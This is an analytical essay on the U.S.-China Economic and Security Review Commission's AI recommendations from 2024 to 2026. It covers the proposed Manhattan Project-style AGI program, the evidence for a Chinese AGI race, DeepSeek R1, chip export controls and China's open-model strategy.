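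The best-documented use of generative AI was in propaganda. Microsoft reported that a group linked to the Communist Party had posted suspected AI-generated audio on the day of Taiwan's election in January 2024. The audio made the businessman Terry Gou appear to endorse a candidate he had not endorsed. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that language models could make such campaigns cheaper, larger and more convincing. When Helberg asked whether the PLA was training its own models to target Americans, Beauchamp-Mustafaga said he would not be surprised but could not point to public research showing this.

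PLA commanders also had reasons to distrust AI. China has fought no recent war that could supply realistic training data, and an enemy could corrupt the data China did have. Stokes added that officers answerable to a political commissar might not risk using a system that behaves unpredictably. But Xi has publicly criticized his commanders' competence, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga worried that Xi might one day prefer "a magical AI system" to their judgment.

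The commission discussed several of these obstacles in the chapter but left them out of its key finding on AI, as it had in 2019 and 2023. The finding lists decision-making among China's military uses of AI but omits that few of the known contracts were for command systems.

American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. Stokes had told the commission in February that such talks were worthwhile but should begin with basic subjects, such as how each side tests its systems and keeps people in control of nuclear weapons. He thought an arms control agreement with verification might be decades away.

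## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-like program to build AGI

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal comes first in the technology chapter and, according to MeriTalk, was the top recommendation of the report's 32. *Questions unasked and unanswered*, a post in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, joked that week that the proposal had made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once, and found little else in the report notable.

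### What the commission asked Congress to do

The commission's definition requires AGI both to match people and to surpass the sharpest minds, so a contractor could not use it to determine when the work was finished. MeriTalk and Hyperdimensional both quoted a version with "usurp" in place of "surpass," so the commission probably corrected the wording after the release.

The commission named two actions. One was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". Congress usually approves funding one year at a time, and agencies can generally commit only what Congress has already given them. With multiyear authority, an agency can promise to keep buying for several years. A company with a five-year order for computing power can borrow against it to build a data center, which would be harder with a one-year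 contract.

Existing law lets the Pentagon make multiyear purchases only if the product has a stable design and the technical risk is not excessive. Nobody has a stable design for AGI, which may be why the commission asked for "broad" authority. The government would also take on more of the risk, because it might still owe money for older chips or methods if better ones appeared in the second year.

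The other action was to have the secretary of defense give a "DX" rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that let the government have its orders filled first. A supplier must generally accept an order rated DO and fill it before ordinary commercial orders, and an order rated DX goes ahead of both. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so the priority also covers parts and materials. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few urgent programs. In 2007, it gave the rating to armored vehicles that protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

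If a federal AGI project ordered 50,000 Nvidia chips with a DX rating, Nvidia would have to ship them before filling competing orders from Microsoft or Meta. A maker of electrical transformers would also have to put DX-rated orders for the project's data center first. But the rating would not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so it could change who received the chips more easily than how many TSMC produced. One DX order also has no automatic precedence over another, so the rating would give each order less of an advantage as it covered more of the AI industry. AI companies would also compete on equal terms with the Pentagon's most urgent weapons programs.

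The commission did not name a lead agency, a budget or a deadline. Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters noted that it stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. Neither action deals with testing an AGI system for safety or protecting it from theft. In February, Jacob Stokes of CNAS had told the commission that protecting American algorithms and data from Chinese espionage would be critical.

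### Where the idea came from

The chapter does not explain where the proposal came from. The proposal's main public advocate on the commission was Jacob Helberg, who was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the US military and could gain from more federal AI spending. This connection is relevant when weighing his advocacy, although it does not make his argument wrong.

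Helberg had set out much of the reasoning nine months earlier, when he opened the Commission's hearing on emerging technology. He called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could "solve any puzzle", from finding a weakness in software to locating tanks in a satellite image or anticipating an enemy's options. He did not use the term AGI, but he described something close to it. He said that the greatest risk to America was underestimating how much intelligence would change military power in the next decade, and that "technology dominance should be our north star".

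Helberg's main example compared Israel with Nigeria. Nigeria has large oil reserves and more than 21 times as many people, yet Israel has the stronger military and, he said, the larger economy. He attributed this to technology. But the two countries also differ in education, institutions and foreign alliances, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to technology, let alone what AGI would add.

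The comparison with the Manhattan Project was already common in 2024. In June, *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by about 2027 and a government project to build it. In July, the Washington Post reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. By the fall, as the commission noted, the Biden administration was meeting with AI, chip and data center companies about building and powering more data centers. Trump won the presidential election two weeks before the commission's report came out. The commissioners may have drawn on any of this, but they have not published an account of how they chose the proposal.

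The commissioners' vote gave the AGI program formal support from members other than Helberg. But they were voting on a report with 32 recommendations, so the vote is poor evidence of how strongly each member favored this one, which was listed first.

### The evidence for a Chinese race to AGI

On the day of the release, Helberg told Martina and Tong that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's chapter does not support this claim. It uses the term AGI only in the recommendation, not in the account of Chinese AI that follows.

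The closest evidence concerns China's general ambitions. Chinese commentators called AlphaGo's defeat of the country's top Go player in May 2017 a "Sputnik moment", and two months later the State Council issued its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to transform traditional industries with digital technology. A government that wanted more productive factories would adopt both policies whether or not it believed in AGI.

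The commission also described earlier Chinese national programs. Project 596 produced an atomic bomb by 1964. Two later programs, begun in 1986 and 1997, paid for work on quantum communications, solar power and a supercomputer that was once the world's fastest. In 2023 the Communist Party created a central commission to direct science and technology. These examples show that Beijing can concentrate money and scientists on a goal, but not that it had chosen AGI as one.

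The material on AI models is no stronger. The commission found "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to build advanced models, and counted about 50 Chinese companies working on them in June 2024. In a footnote, it mentioned WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. But the same footnote cites Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, who explained that more parameters do not make a better system without matching increases in data and computing power. Another project, from an institute under the internet regulator, was far from general intelligence. It was a language model based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy that took its answers from a fixed pool of official documents and outlets.

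At the February hearing, Ngor Luong's testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission covered investment, institutions and regulation in commercial AI. Stokes's written testimony covered military AI and did not mention AGI. He expected most of the changes AI would bring to the Chinese military in the near and medium term to be "incremental and narrow", though some later ones could be "revolutionary and general". He added that any AI revolution in warfare was still in its infancy, "if it happens at all".

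Stokes did warn that China reveals so little about its military modernization that a secret breakthrough could surprise the United States. He therefore advised Washington to spend more on tracking Chinese progress, "or lack thereof", in military AI. The commission could have made the same request about AGI before or when it recommended a race.

Helberg may have learned something from classified briefings that he could not publish. That would explain the missing evidence, but outsiders would still be unable to judge his claim.

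### Garrison Lovely's criticism and a reader's reply

The journalist Garrison Lovely published the best-known criticism in his AI politics newsletter on the day the report was released. He searched the full report for AGI and found only a handful of mentions, all in passages recommending the program. He argued that if the commission had solid evidence that China was racing to build AGI, the report should have included it, though he did not claim to know that China was not racing. He also objected that Reuters had printed Helberg's claim unchallenged in a short article that far more people would read.

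Lovely then looked for evidence of China's aims in its own documents. The 2017 plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the Chinese AI industry in 2030, which he converted to about $190 billion. A commercial forecast for 2030 put the Chinese market at $155 billion and the American one at $224 billion. Because some forecasters expect AGI to raise economic growth far beyond anything in history, he concluded that Beijing was planning for ordinary industrial growth. He also cited a party document of July 2024 that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered the clearest sign yet that concerns about AI safety had reached China's top leaders.

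A reader named Seth agreed that China had probably not been racing but found this part of the argument weak. He wrote that almost everyone had changed their views on AI since 2017, so an official plan from that year was a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. He was right about the plan, which predated GPT-3 by three years and could hardly have set a target for a technology that few officials anywhere then took seriously. Lovely accepted that the plan was not the best guide but replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself "pretty convincing evidence".

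The chapter's lack of evidence for a Chinese AGI program is a good reason to doubt the basis for the recommendation, but only a weak reason to think that China had no program. If the commission's staff had searched Chinese budgets, speeches and purchasing records and found no sign of one, that would be good evidence that none existed, but the chapter does not describe any such search.

Lovely also listed technical errors. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, since the first ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. It described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". It also wrote that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text", which makes little sense. Seth thought such corrections were irrelevant or even harmful, because a person can get the details wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely answered that a commission calling for an AI arms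 race should have had someone who knew the product names read the draft.

The slips suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the passages closely, which is a reason for caution about the commission's technical judgments, but they have no bearing on what China was doing. Lovely also made a mistake when he wrote that the report had 344 endnotes, since the technology chapter alone has more than 600.

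He ended with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens. The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel, because the United States began it largely for fear of a German atomic bomb, and the German program never came close to producing one. Both cases show how a government can commit to an arms program based on a mistaken estimate of its rival, though neither proves that Helberg was wrong about China.

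### Whether a race would make the United States safer

Supporters of the program can argue for it without claiming that China is already racing to build AGI. Helberg told Martina and Tong that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". The commission similarly wrote at the start of the chapter that a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, would tip the balance. If AGI is such a technology, waiting for proof of a Chinese program could leave the United States too little time to build data centers and power plants, which take years.

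This argument holds only if the first country's lead lasts. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949 with the help of stolen designs. Seth used this history to argue that a race might end in a standoff between two countries with AGI. A lead in AI could be even shorter, because a thief can copy a model's parameters, whereas a country that steals a bomb design must still produce the uranium or plutonium. A lead of months might be decisive if AGI could quickly design better versions of itself, but it would be worth much less if progress remained gradual. The commission did not discuss which was more likely, although the program's value depends on it.

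Critics also argued that the program could start the race it was meant to win. Seth thought China was probably then deciding whether to pursue AGI, based partly on American intentions. He wanted any call for a race to include a promise to share the benefits with the world, because a hostile program would leave other powers little choice but to compete.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a similar argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They assumed, as advocates of a race usually do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They argued that a rival that saw itself losing would therefore have strong reasons to attack before the leader finished. Both sides would also cut back on safety work to save time, and the winner might lose control of the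 system. Even if it kept control, so much power in a few hands could endanger its own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman compared the situation to a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer that neither raced and races only because it fears the other will, so accurate information about the rival matters a great deal. If Katzke and Futerman are right, an unsupported statement that China is racing could help start a race that neither government wanted.

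*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that China would notice a crash program to build AGI and would not simply wait for it to succeed. China could steal the models, hack the data centers or, in the extreme case, bomb them. The paper argued that the threat of such actions would deter any country from a bid for AI dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

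The comparison with nuclear deterrence is uncertain, because a government can see a missile launch more easily than it can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. But the paper correctly noted that the commission's proposal did not plan for an enemy who knew where the facilities were. The leaders of the original Manhattan Project did not have to, because their project was secret, whereas the commission proposed its program in public and the data centers would be visible from space.

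A supporter could reply that China may race whatever Washington does, and that a country with a comfortable lead has time to work on safety. This is a reasonable argument for staying ahead, but it is less persuasive for a crash program, because the purpose of such a program is speed and the commission did not propose using any of the lead for safety.

### What China appears to want

In testimony to the House Select Committee on China on April 16, 2026, Kyle Chan (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, contradicted Helberg's claim. He said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, research, education and government. In his account, China is in several races of its own to make models cheaper to run, spread their use, and put AI into robots, vehicles and other machines.

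Chan acknowledged that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about trying to achieve AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

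Liang's interview, published four months before the commission's report, would have supported Helberg better than anything in the chapter, which does not mention DeepSeek. But a company's ambition is weak evidence of a government program. OpenAI had pursued AGI since 2015 without a federal project behind it. Judged by companies' stated goals, both countries were racing toward AGI in 2024, and the United States had started first.

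Company spending is consistent with Chan's account. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest were only about computing power and AGI.

Chan attributed China's priorities partly to Beijing's policy and partly to shortages of chips and capital. It may be hard to tell from China's behavior whether its government does not want AGI or cannot yet pursue it. If the shortages are the main cause, China's aims could change as its domestic chips improve.

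Chan applied the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" to China's effort to make its own semiconductors. That effort has the features of a crash program. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls, Huawei coordinates a network of factories and equipment makers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells. Outsiders have learned a good deal about this work, so they might also expect to see signs of an AGI program on the same scale. They might see those signs late, however, since Reuters did not report on the Shenzhen prototype until December 2025.

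Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term often translated as "AGI" means only broadly capable AI. A translated policy document can therefore appear to set a much larger goal than the original does.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal and one of its most authoritative publications, ran an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. A government that takes this danger seriously has a reason to slow down and seek agreements with other countries, but also a reason to fear being second. The essay is better evidence that party thinkers are considering the question than of how the leadership will respond.

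Together, this evidence favors Chan's reading. Public documents and spending suggest that the Chinese government wants AI used throughout the economy and that a few companies also want AGI. They do not rule out a secret program or a later change of course, but they do not support Helberg's claim that a race was already under way.

### What Congress and the White House did

A year after the report, Congress had not created the program. It took a smaller step in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of advanced AI, including AGI. The committee's tasks include studying rival countries' progress, the kind of assessment that the commission's chapter lacked.

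Presidents of both parties acted mainly on data centers and science. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, Joe Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer federal land to companies for AI data centers. A week later, Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a private plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest up to $500 billion in them.

The closest parallel to the commission's language is in an executive order Trump signed on November 24, 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, use it to train AI models for research, and have AI agents test hypotheses and automate laboratory work.

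| | Manhattan Project | The commission's 2024 proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | AGI | Faster scientific discovery with AI |
| Lead agency | US Army | Not named | Energy Department |
| Who does the work | Army laboratories and plants run by universities and companies | AI, cloud and data center companies with multiyear contracts | National laboratories, with companies and universities |
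| Cost | About $2 billion in the 1940s | Not stated | No sum in the order |

The shared comparison is weak evidence that the commission influenced the order. Trump's allies had used the phrase before the commission did, and his energy secretary, Chris Wright, had been calling AI a second Manhattan Project since early 2025. Helberg joined the administration that year as an under secretary of state, but the order assigns the work to a different department. The order's goal also differs from the commission's. A system that designs better batteries or reactors could meet the aims of the Genesis Mission without coming close to the commission's definition of AGI.

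The original Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, more than 18 times as much. The commission had wanted Congress to pay companies to build at a scale and pace that would secure American leadership in AGI. The companies funded much of that construction with their own profits and investors' money, without the contracts or the DX rating.

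## 2025: DeepSeek and China's manufacturing base

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3, a general language model released a month earlier. The company gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition on the first attempt, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. Anyone could download R1 and use it commercially. A week after the release, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day.

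The cost that made headlines, about $6 million, was for V3 rather than R1. DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips spent on the final training run and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

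That November, the commission wrote in *U.S.-China Economic and Trade Relations (Year in Review)* (2025), a chapter of its annual report, that China had "proven it can still produce world-class AI models with less computing power". It judged that DeepSeek's models performed about as well as leading American ones, with far less compute for training and much lower running costs, but gave no dollar figure. OpenAI had not published the compute behind o1, so "far less" was an estimate. Still, this was a large change from 2024, when the commission had cited industry insiders who thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind.

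R1 is weaker evidence against the chip controls than it may appear. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and which the Commerce Department did not restrict until October 2023. R1 therefore showed what good engineers could do with chips that the first version of the controls allowed. The commission also predicted that Chinese companies would remain competitive "for the foreseeable future", but less than a year of model releases is weak evidence for that prediction.

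### The February hearing

Seventeen days after R1 came out, the commission held a hearing on *Made in China 2025: Who Is Winning?* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2025). *Opening Statement of Vice Chair Randall Schriver* (Schriver, 2025), by one of the hearing's co-chairs, called Made in China 2025 "an audacious project" and said its successes showed that other governments should take the Communist Party's stated ambitions seriously.

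No panel was specifically about AI, but Macao News' *China could win 'the next industrial revolution,' US congressional hearing told* (2025) reported that the hearing highlighted Chinese progress in AI and humanoid robots. Adams's *China Set Out to Dominate Global Advanced Manufacturing by 2025* (2025) treated DeepSeek's success as a sign of progress toward the plan's goals. But AI was not one of the plan's ten sectors, and DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund, so R1 provides little evidence of whether the plan worked.

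Several witnesses were more concerned with factories. Liza Tobin, of the risk advisory firm Garnaut Global, called manufacturing China's "key strategic advantage" and warned that it could let China outproduce the United States in a long war. De La Bruyère (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, similarly argued that Beijing uses industrial capacity to project power. The economist Barry Naughton described how the goals of Chinese industrial policy had changed since 2006. The commission later cited his point that the Made in China 2025 plan had turned from quick export opportunities toward technologies useful across the whole economy.

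Chair Reva Price asked the four witnesses on the technology panel who was winning. According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group for domestic producers, Tim Khang of Strider Technologies, a business intelligence company, answered that China was doing "a lot of the winning right now" but that the United States was still ahead.

### How one industry helps the next

The commission built its main argument of 2025 on the link between factories and new technology. It set this out in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), another chapter of the annual report. The argument has four steps:

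1. The state supports an industry until it has many suppliers, skilled workers and experienced factories. The commission called these shared resources an "industrial commons", a term popularized by Gary Pisano and Willy Shih of Harvard Business School.
2. A second industry uses the same suppliers and engineers, so it can start faster and at lower cost.
3. The second industry's orders push suppliers to improve their parts, which also helps the first industry.
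4. Too many companies enter each industry and profits fall, so the survivors look for new markets nearby.

The idea came largely from Kyle Chan, then a researcher at Princeton, who testified at the February hearing. Two days after R1's release, he had published a diagram of Chinese companies in overlapping industries such as cars, batteries, drones and chips. The commission reprinted it under the title "Interlocking Innovation Flywheels" and cautioned that it was only illustrative. In 2024 the commission had used "flywheel" to describe how Nvidia's chips and software reinforce each other. In 2025 it applied the word to a whole economy, and in 2026 it extended the idea to open models.

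Its main example was the progression from batteries to cars to humanoid robots. BYD began as a maker of cellphone batteries, moved into car batteries and became a leading maker of electric cars. Electric cars also need motors, cameras, chips, cooling systems and driver-assistance software. Humanoid robots use versions of all of these, so a carmaker that builds a robot can buy many of the parts from its existing suppliers. Carmakers and self-driving companies were also developing the AI models that control robots. XPeng, for example, was designing its own chips to serve as the "brain" of both its cars and its humanoids.

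The evidence for these links varies:

| Link | What the commission offered | How well it supports the link |
|---|---|---|
| Phone batteries to electric cars | BYD's history | One company's path, without cost figures |
| Factory robots to cheaper manufacturing | A study that found productivity about 10 percent higher in firms that adopted robots | Well, for factories in general |
| Car parts to humanoid robots | Seven of eight listed types of component in use at Chinese companies that make both | Shows overlap, but not how much money it saves |
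| Carmakers to humanoid production | Working prototypes at five of ten carmakers | Shows interest, but not sales or useful work |
| Car factories to cheaper humanoids | A forecast that carmakers' costs could fall to two-thirds of robot companies' current prices | Weakly; it compares a future cost with a present price |
| Driving software to robot AI | Examples of companies working on both | No figures on shared data or better performance |

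The forecast came from a researcher at China's industry ministry, which promotes humanoid robots. The last link matters most for AI and has the least evidence. Driving data may help a robot recognize a pedestrian, but it contains little about how to grip a cup or fold a shirt. The commission did not show how much of what a company learns from cars applies to robots.

The figures on ordinary factory robots are much better. China had 1.76 million of them at work in 2023, 41 percent of the world total, and bought more than half of all new ones. Chinese suppliers' share of the home market rose to 47 percent in 2023 after staying around 28 percent for a decade. The commission also reported that China went from 19 robots per 10,000 workers in 2015 to 470 in 2023. But in 2017 it had put the 2015 figure at 49. In 2025 it reused its 2017 numbers for the United States and South Korea but not the one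 for China, and it did not explain the difference. The increase was about 25-fold by the newer figure and less than tenfold by the older one.

In 2017 the commission had treated duplication among Chinese robot makers mainly as a weakness, but in 2025 it argued that overcapacity, though wasteful, could speed up innovation by forcing companies to become more efficient or find new products. More than 100 brands sold electric and hybrid cars in China in 2024, and the consultancy AlixPartners expected only 15 Chinese electric car brands to remain by 2030. Some carmakers may have turned to humanoid robots because they could no longer make money from cars.

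Advanced chips are a difficult case for the theory. China accounted for 54 percent of world consumer electronics exports in 2023, which gave its chipmakers customers, engineers and suppliers nearby. They also had heavy state support, yet China missed its targets for advanced semiconductors. Strength in a related industry cannot easily make up for the lack of ASML's most advanced lithography machines.

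The commission acknowledged other evidence against Chinese industrial policy. One study found that direct subsidies did little for productivity and tended to go to less productive companies. Foreign companies also built part of the industrial commons. Apple agreed in 2016 to invest $275 billion in China over five years and placed engineers with more than 1,600 Chinese partners. The commission counted this as a success of Chinese policy because officials had pressed Apple for such commitments. But that success may be hard to repeat in industries that foreign companies are leaving.

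The flywheel argument is therefore persuasive for products that share many parts but less so for AI models. It helps explain why Chinese companies could build robots quickly, but it does not explain R1, which DeepSeek trained on American chips. It may be more useful for understanding how AI will spread through Chinese industry. In August 2025 Beijing issued an "AI Plus" strategy, with goals of 70 percent adoption of AI agents and applications across six areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

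### AI in the military

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission described AI and quantum computing as "over-the-horizon" technologies that could speed up the growth of China's military and intelligence capabilities. Its *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* (2025) gives more specific examples of influence operations, including pro-China accounts that used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures in 2024 to stir up arguments among Americans over immigration, drugs and abortion. It also includes a claim that China spread AI images of "debris" from French fighter jets after the clash between India and Pakistan in May 2025, but the commission later issued a correction to that entry.

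The commission also warned that the American and Chinese militaries had never discussed AI with each other, at either senior or working level, even though the two governments had held talks in Geneva in 2024. It thought the lack of serious military contact made a miscalculation more likely.

### Chip controls and electricity

In a key finding, the commission said that Chinese companies had made "notable progress" in chips and AI despite the export controls. SMIC had begun mass production of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which had been behind schedule a year earlier. But only an estimated 20 to 40 percent of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 60 to 90 percent at TSMC, and the commission thought SMIC could not keep producing at such low yields without heavy subsidies.

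Smuggling had also continued, though the commission doubted in 2023 that it was viable in the long term. It now cited a Financial Times estimate that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips into China after Washington tightened the controls in April 2025.

The most disputed chip was Nvidia's H20, a less powerful product designed for China. The Commerce Department blocked its sale there in April and allowed it again in July. Administration officials argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and two or three generations behind. Twenty critics replied in an open letter that the H20 was especially good at inference, which reasoning models like R1 need in large amounts. The commission called the critics "leading national security experts". Those it named included Tobin, who had testified before it in February.

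In September, China's internet regulator told Chinese companies to cancel orders for Nvidia chips made for their market. This complicated both arguments, because chips that Chinese companies were not allowed to buy could neither keep China dependent on them nor do much for Chinese AI. In October, China also announced that it would decide case by case whether to approve exports of certain rare earths used in advanced chips and AI development, apparently to counter the American controls.

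U.S. policy was also unsettled. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and would have required licenses to export some unpublished model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

The commission held a hearing on China's domestic energy supply and its influence abroad. In the introduction to its annual report, the commission warned that Chinese producers had significant control over key energy infrastructure equipment and that Chinese hackers had positioned themselves to disrupt American power systems in a crisis. Data centers rely on the same grid and much of the same equipment, so either problem could slow American AI even if the supply of chips were secure.

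### Renting chips instead of selling them

In 2025 the commission proposed using cloud computing to enforce the chip controls. Its 2023 and 2024 reports had treated cloud computing mainly as a way around them. Under the plan, Chinese customers could use chips above a performance threshold over the internet but could not buy them. BIS would set the threshold and adjust it as technology improved. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report suspected military use or espionage.

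The advantage of renting out chips instead of selling them is that the provider can later cut off a customer. Researchers writing for RAND had made a similar proposal that August, which the commission cited in its trade chapter. However, a military laboratory could rent through a front company, and a provider may not be able to tell what a customer is training. The commission's wording was also unclear about the most powerful chips. It wanted the rental rule to apply to chips "not designated as prohibited for export", but then described a license exception for renting out "export-controlled" equipment. Congress would have to decide whether Chinese customers could rent chips that they were forbidden to buy.

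Several other proposals also concerned AI:

- **Enforcement:** BIS would require tracking technology for controlled chips, take in intelligence analysts and reward whistleblowers. It would also replace its presumption that it will deny certain licenses for China with a firm policy of denial.
- **A single economic statecraft agency:** Congress would bring together powers now divided among departments, including sanctions and export controls, according to Beyond the Horizon. The commission expected this to take years, which is why it also wanted to strengthen BIS at once.
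- **Robots and other autonomous systems:** The national security adviser would lead a task force with 180 days to produce plans. Its work would range from investigating Chinese dumping of robots to coordinating with allies on arms control for autonomous weapons.
- **Drone production:** The Pentagon would own a factory, run by a contractor, that could switch quickly between types of unmanned aircraft and vessels. It would give priority to systems that could enter service within 12 to 24 months.

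These proposals fit the commission's account of China better than the AGI program fit its 2024 account. If China's strength lies in turning technology into large numbers of machines, robot policy and drone factories respond to it directly. The commission was also more specific about who would do the work, though it still gave no budget for the factory or the task force.

### What happened to the AGI proposal

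The commission did not repeat its call for a Manhattan Project-like program in its recommendations in the flywheel chapter, which covers advanced chips, quantum computing and robots. The term AGI does not appear in that chapter or in the trade chapter's discussion of DeepSeek and chip controls. Jacob Helberg, the program's main advocate, was no longer a member. The commission therefore appears to have dropped the proposal from its public recommendations, although its classified recommendation on advanced technology could contain a version of it.

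The commission again described a race in its proposal on quantum computing. It asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 and wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build a quantum computer that can break encryption. It also wrote that China was probably hiding its most advanced work. The commission offered little more public evidence for this than Helberg had for his claim about AGI, but it labeled its own claim a presumption, so Congress could ask the intelligence agencies to check it before funding a race.

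## 2026: open models, industrial data and control of the AI stack

In *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper, Ngor Luong of the commission's staff argued that China could gain a lasting advantage in AI even if the most capable models remained American. Luong described two loops. In the digital loop, Chinese companies publish open models, developers around the world adapt them, and the adaptations make the models more useful and popular. In the physical loop, factories and robots use the models and produce data that competitors lack. The commission had argued in 2025 that China's manufacturing industries strengthen one another, and Luong added open models to that argument.

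She began with the difference in resources. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 trillion trillion calculations, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the top Chinese model in her comparison. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion, still less than a third of the four American companies' total.

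Luong thought the extra spending was buying less than before. Each generation of models needed more compute for smaller gains, and developers had found ways to improve models without enlarging them. In January 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. These prices are a poor measure of what each company spent, because Beijing subsidizes the use of Chinese models and Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software.

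Luong left open whether China preferred this approach or had adapted to a shortage of chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* leans toward the second explanation, attributing China's focus on cheap open-weight models to constraints that came largely from US export controls. If that is right, Chinese companies might turn to larger and more closed models once they have enough chips, and the strategy she described could be temporary.

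### The digital loop

A Chinese laboratory starts the digital loop by publishing a model's weights. Other developers download the model, train it further for a particular job and often publish the result. DeepSeek transferred the reasoning ability of its R1 model to a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba, and claimed that the resulting model could beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, adapted another Qwen model to describe videos. New companies also use open models to gain recognition. MiniMax, a Shanghai laboratory founded in 2021, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

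Luong's main evidence of growing use came from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models:

- In August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads, according to the ATOM project, which campaigns for more American open models.
- In November and December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese. ByteDance's video model was first.
- Developers uploaded adapted versions of Chinese models nearly twice as fast as they did for American ones.
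- Qwen had more than 100,000 adapted versions, the most of any model family.

She also counted releases, using a database from the research group Epoch AI. The number of Chinese open models grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, and the number of American ones from 213 to 622. China's growth was much faster, but it started from a low base, and American developers added more models (409, compared with 305). The Chinese government claimed 1,509 open models in July 2025, and Luong warned that some counts include every modified copy of an existing model.

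The step from use to improvement is the weakest part of the digital loop. A company that runs Qwen on its own computers does not have to send anything back to Alibaba. Alibaba benefits only if the company publishes its changes, reports a fault or becomes a paying customer. The 100,000 adapted versions are better evidence of improvement because their makers published them, but the count includes files that were only compressed to save memory. Luong did not estimate how many of the versions had improved a later Qwen model.

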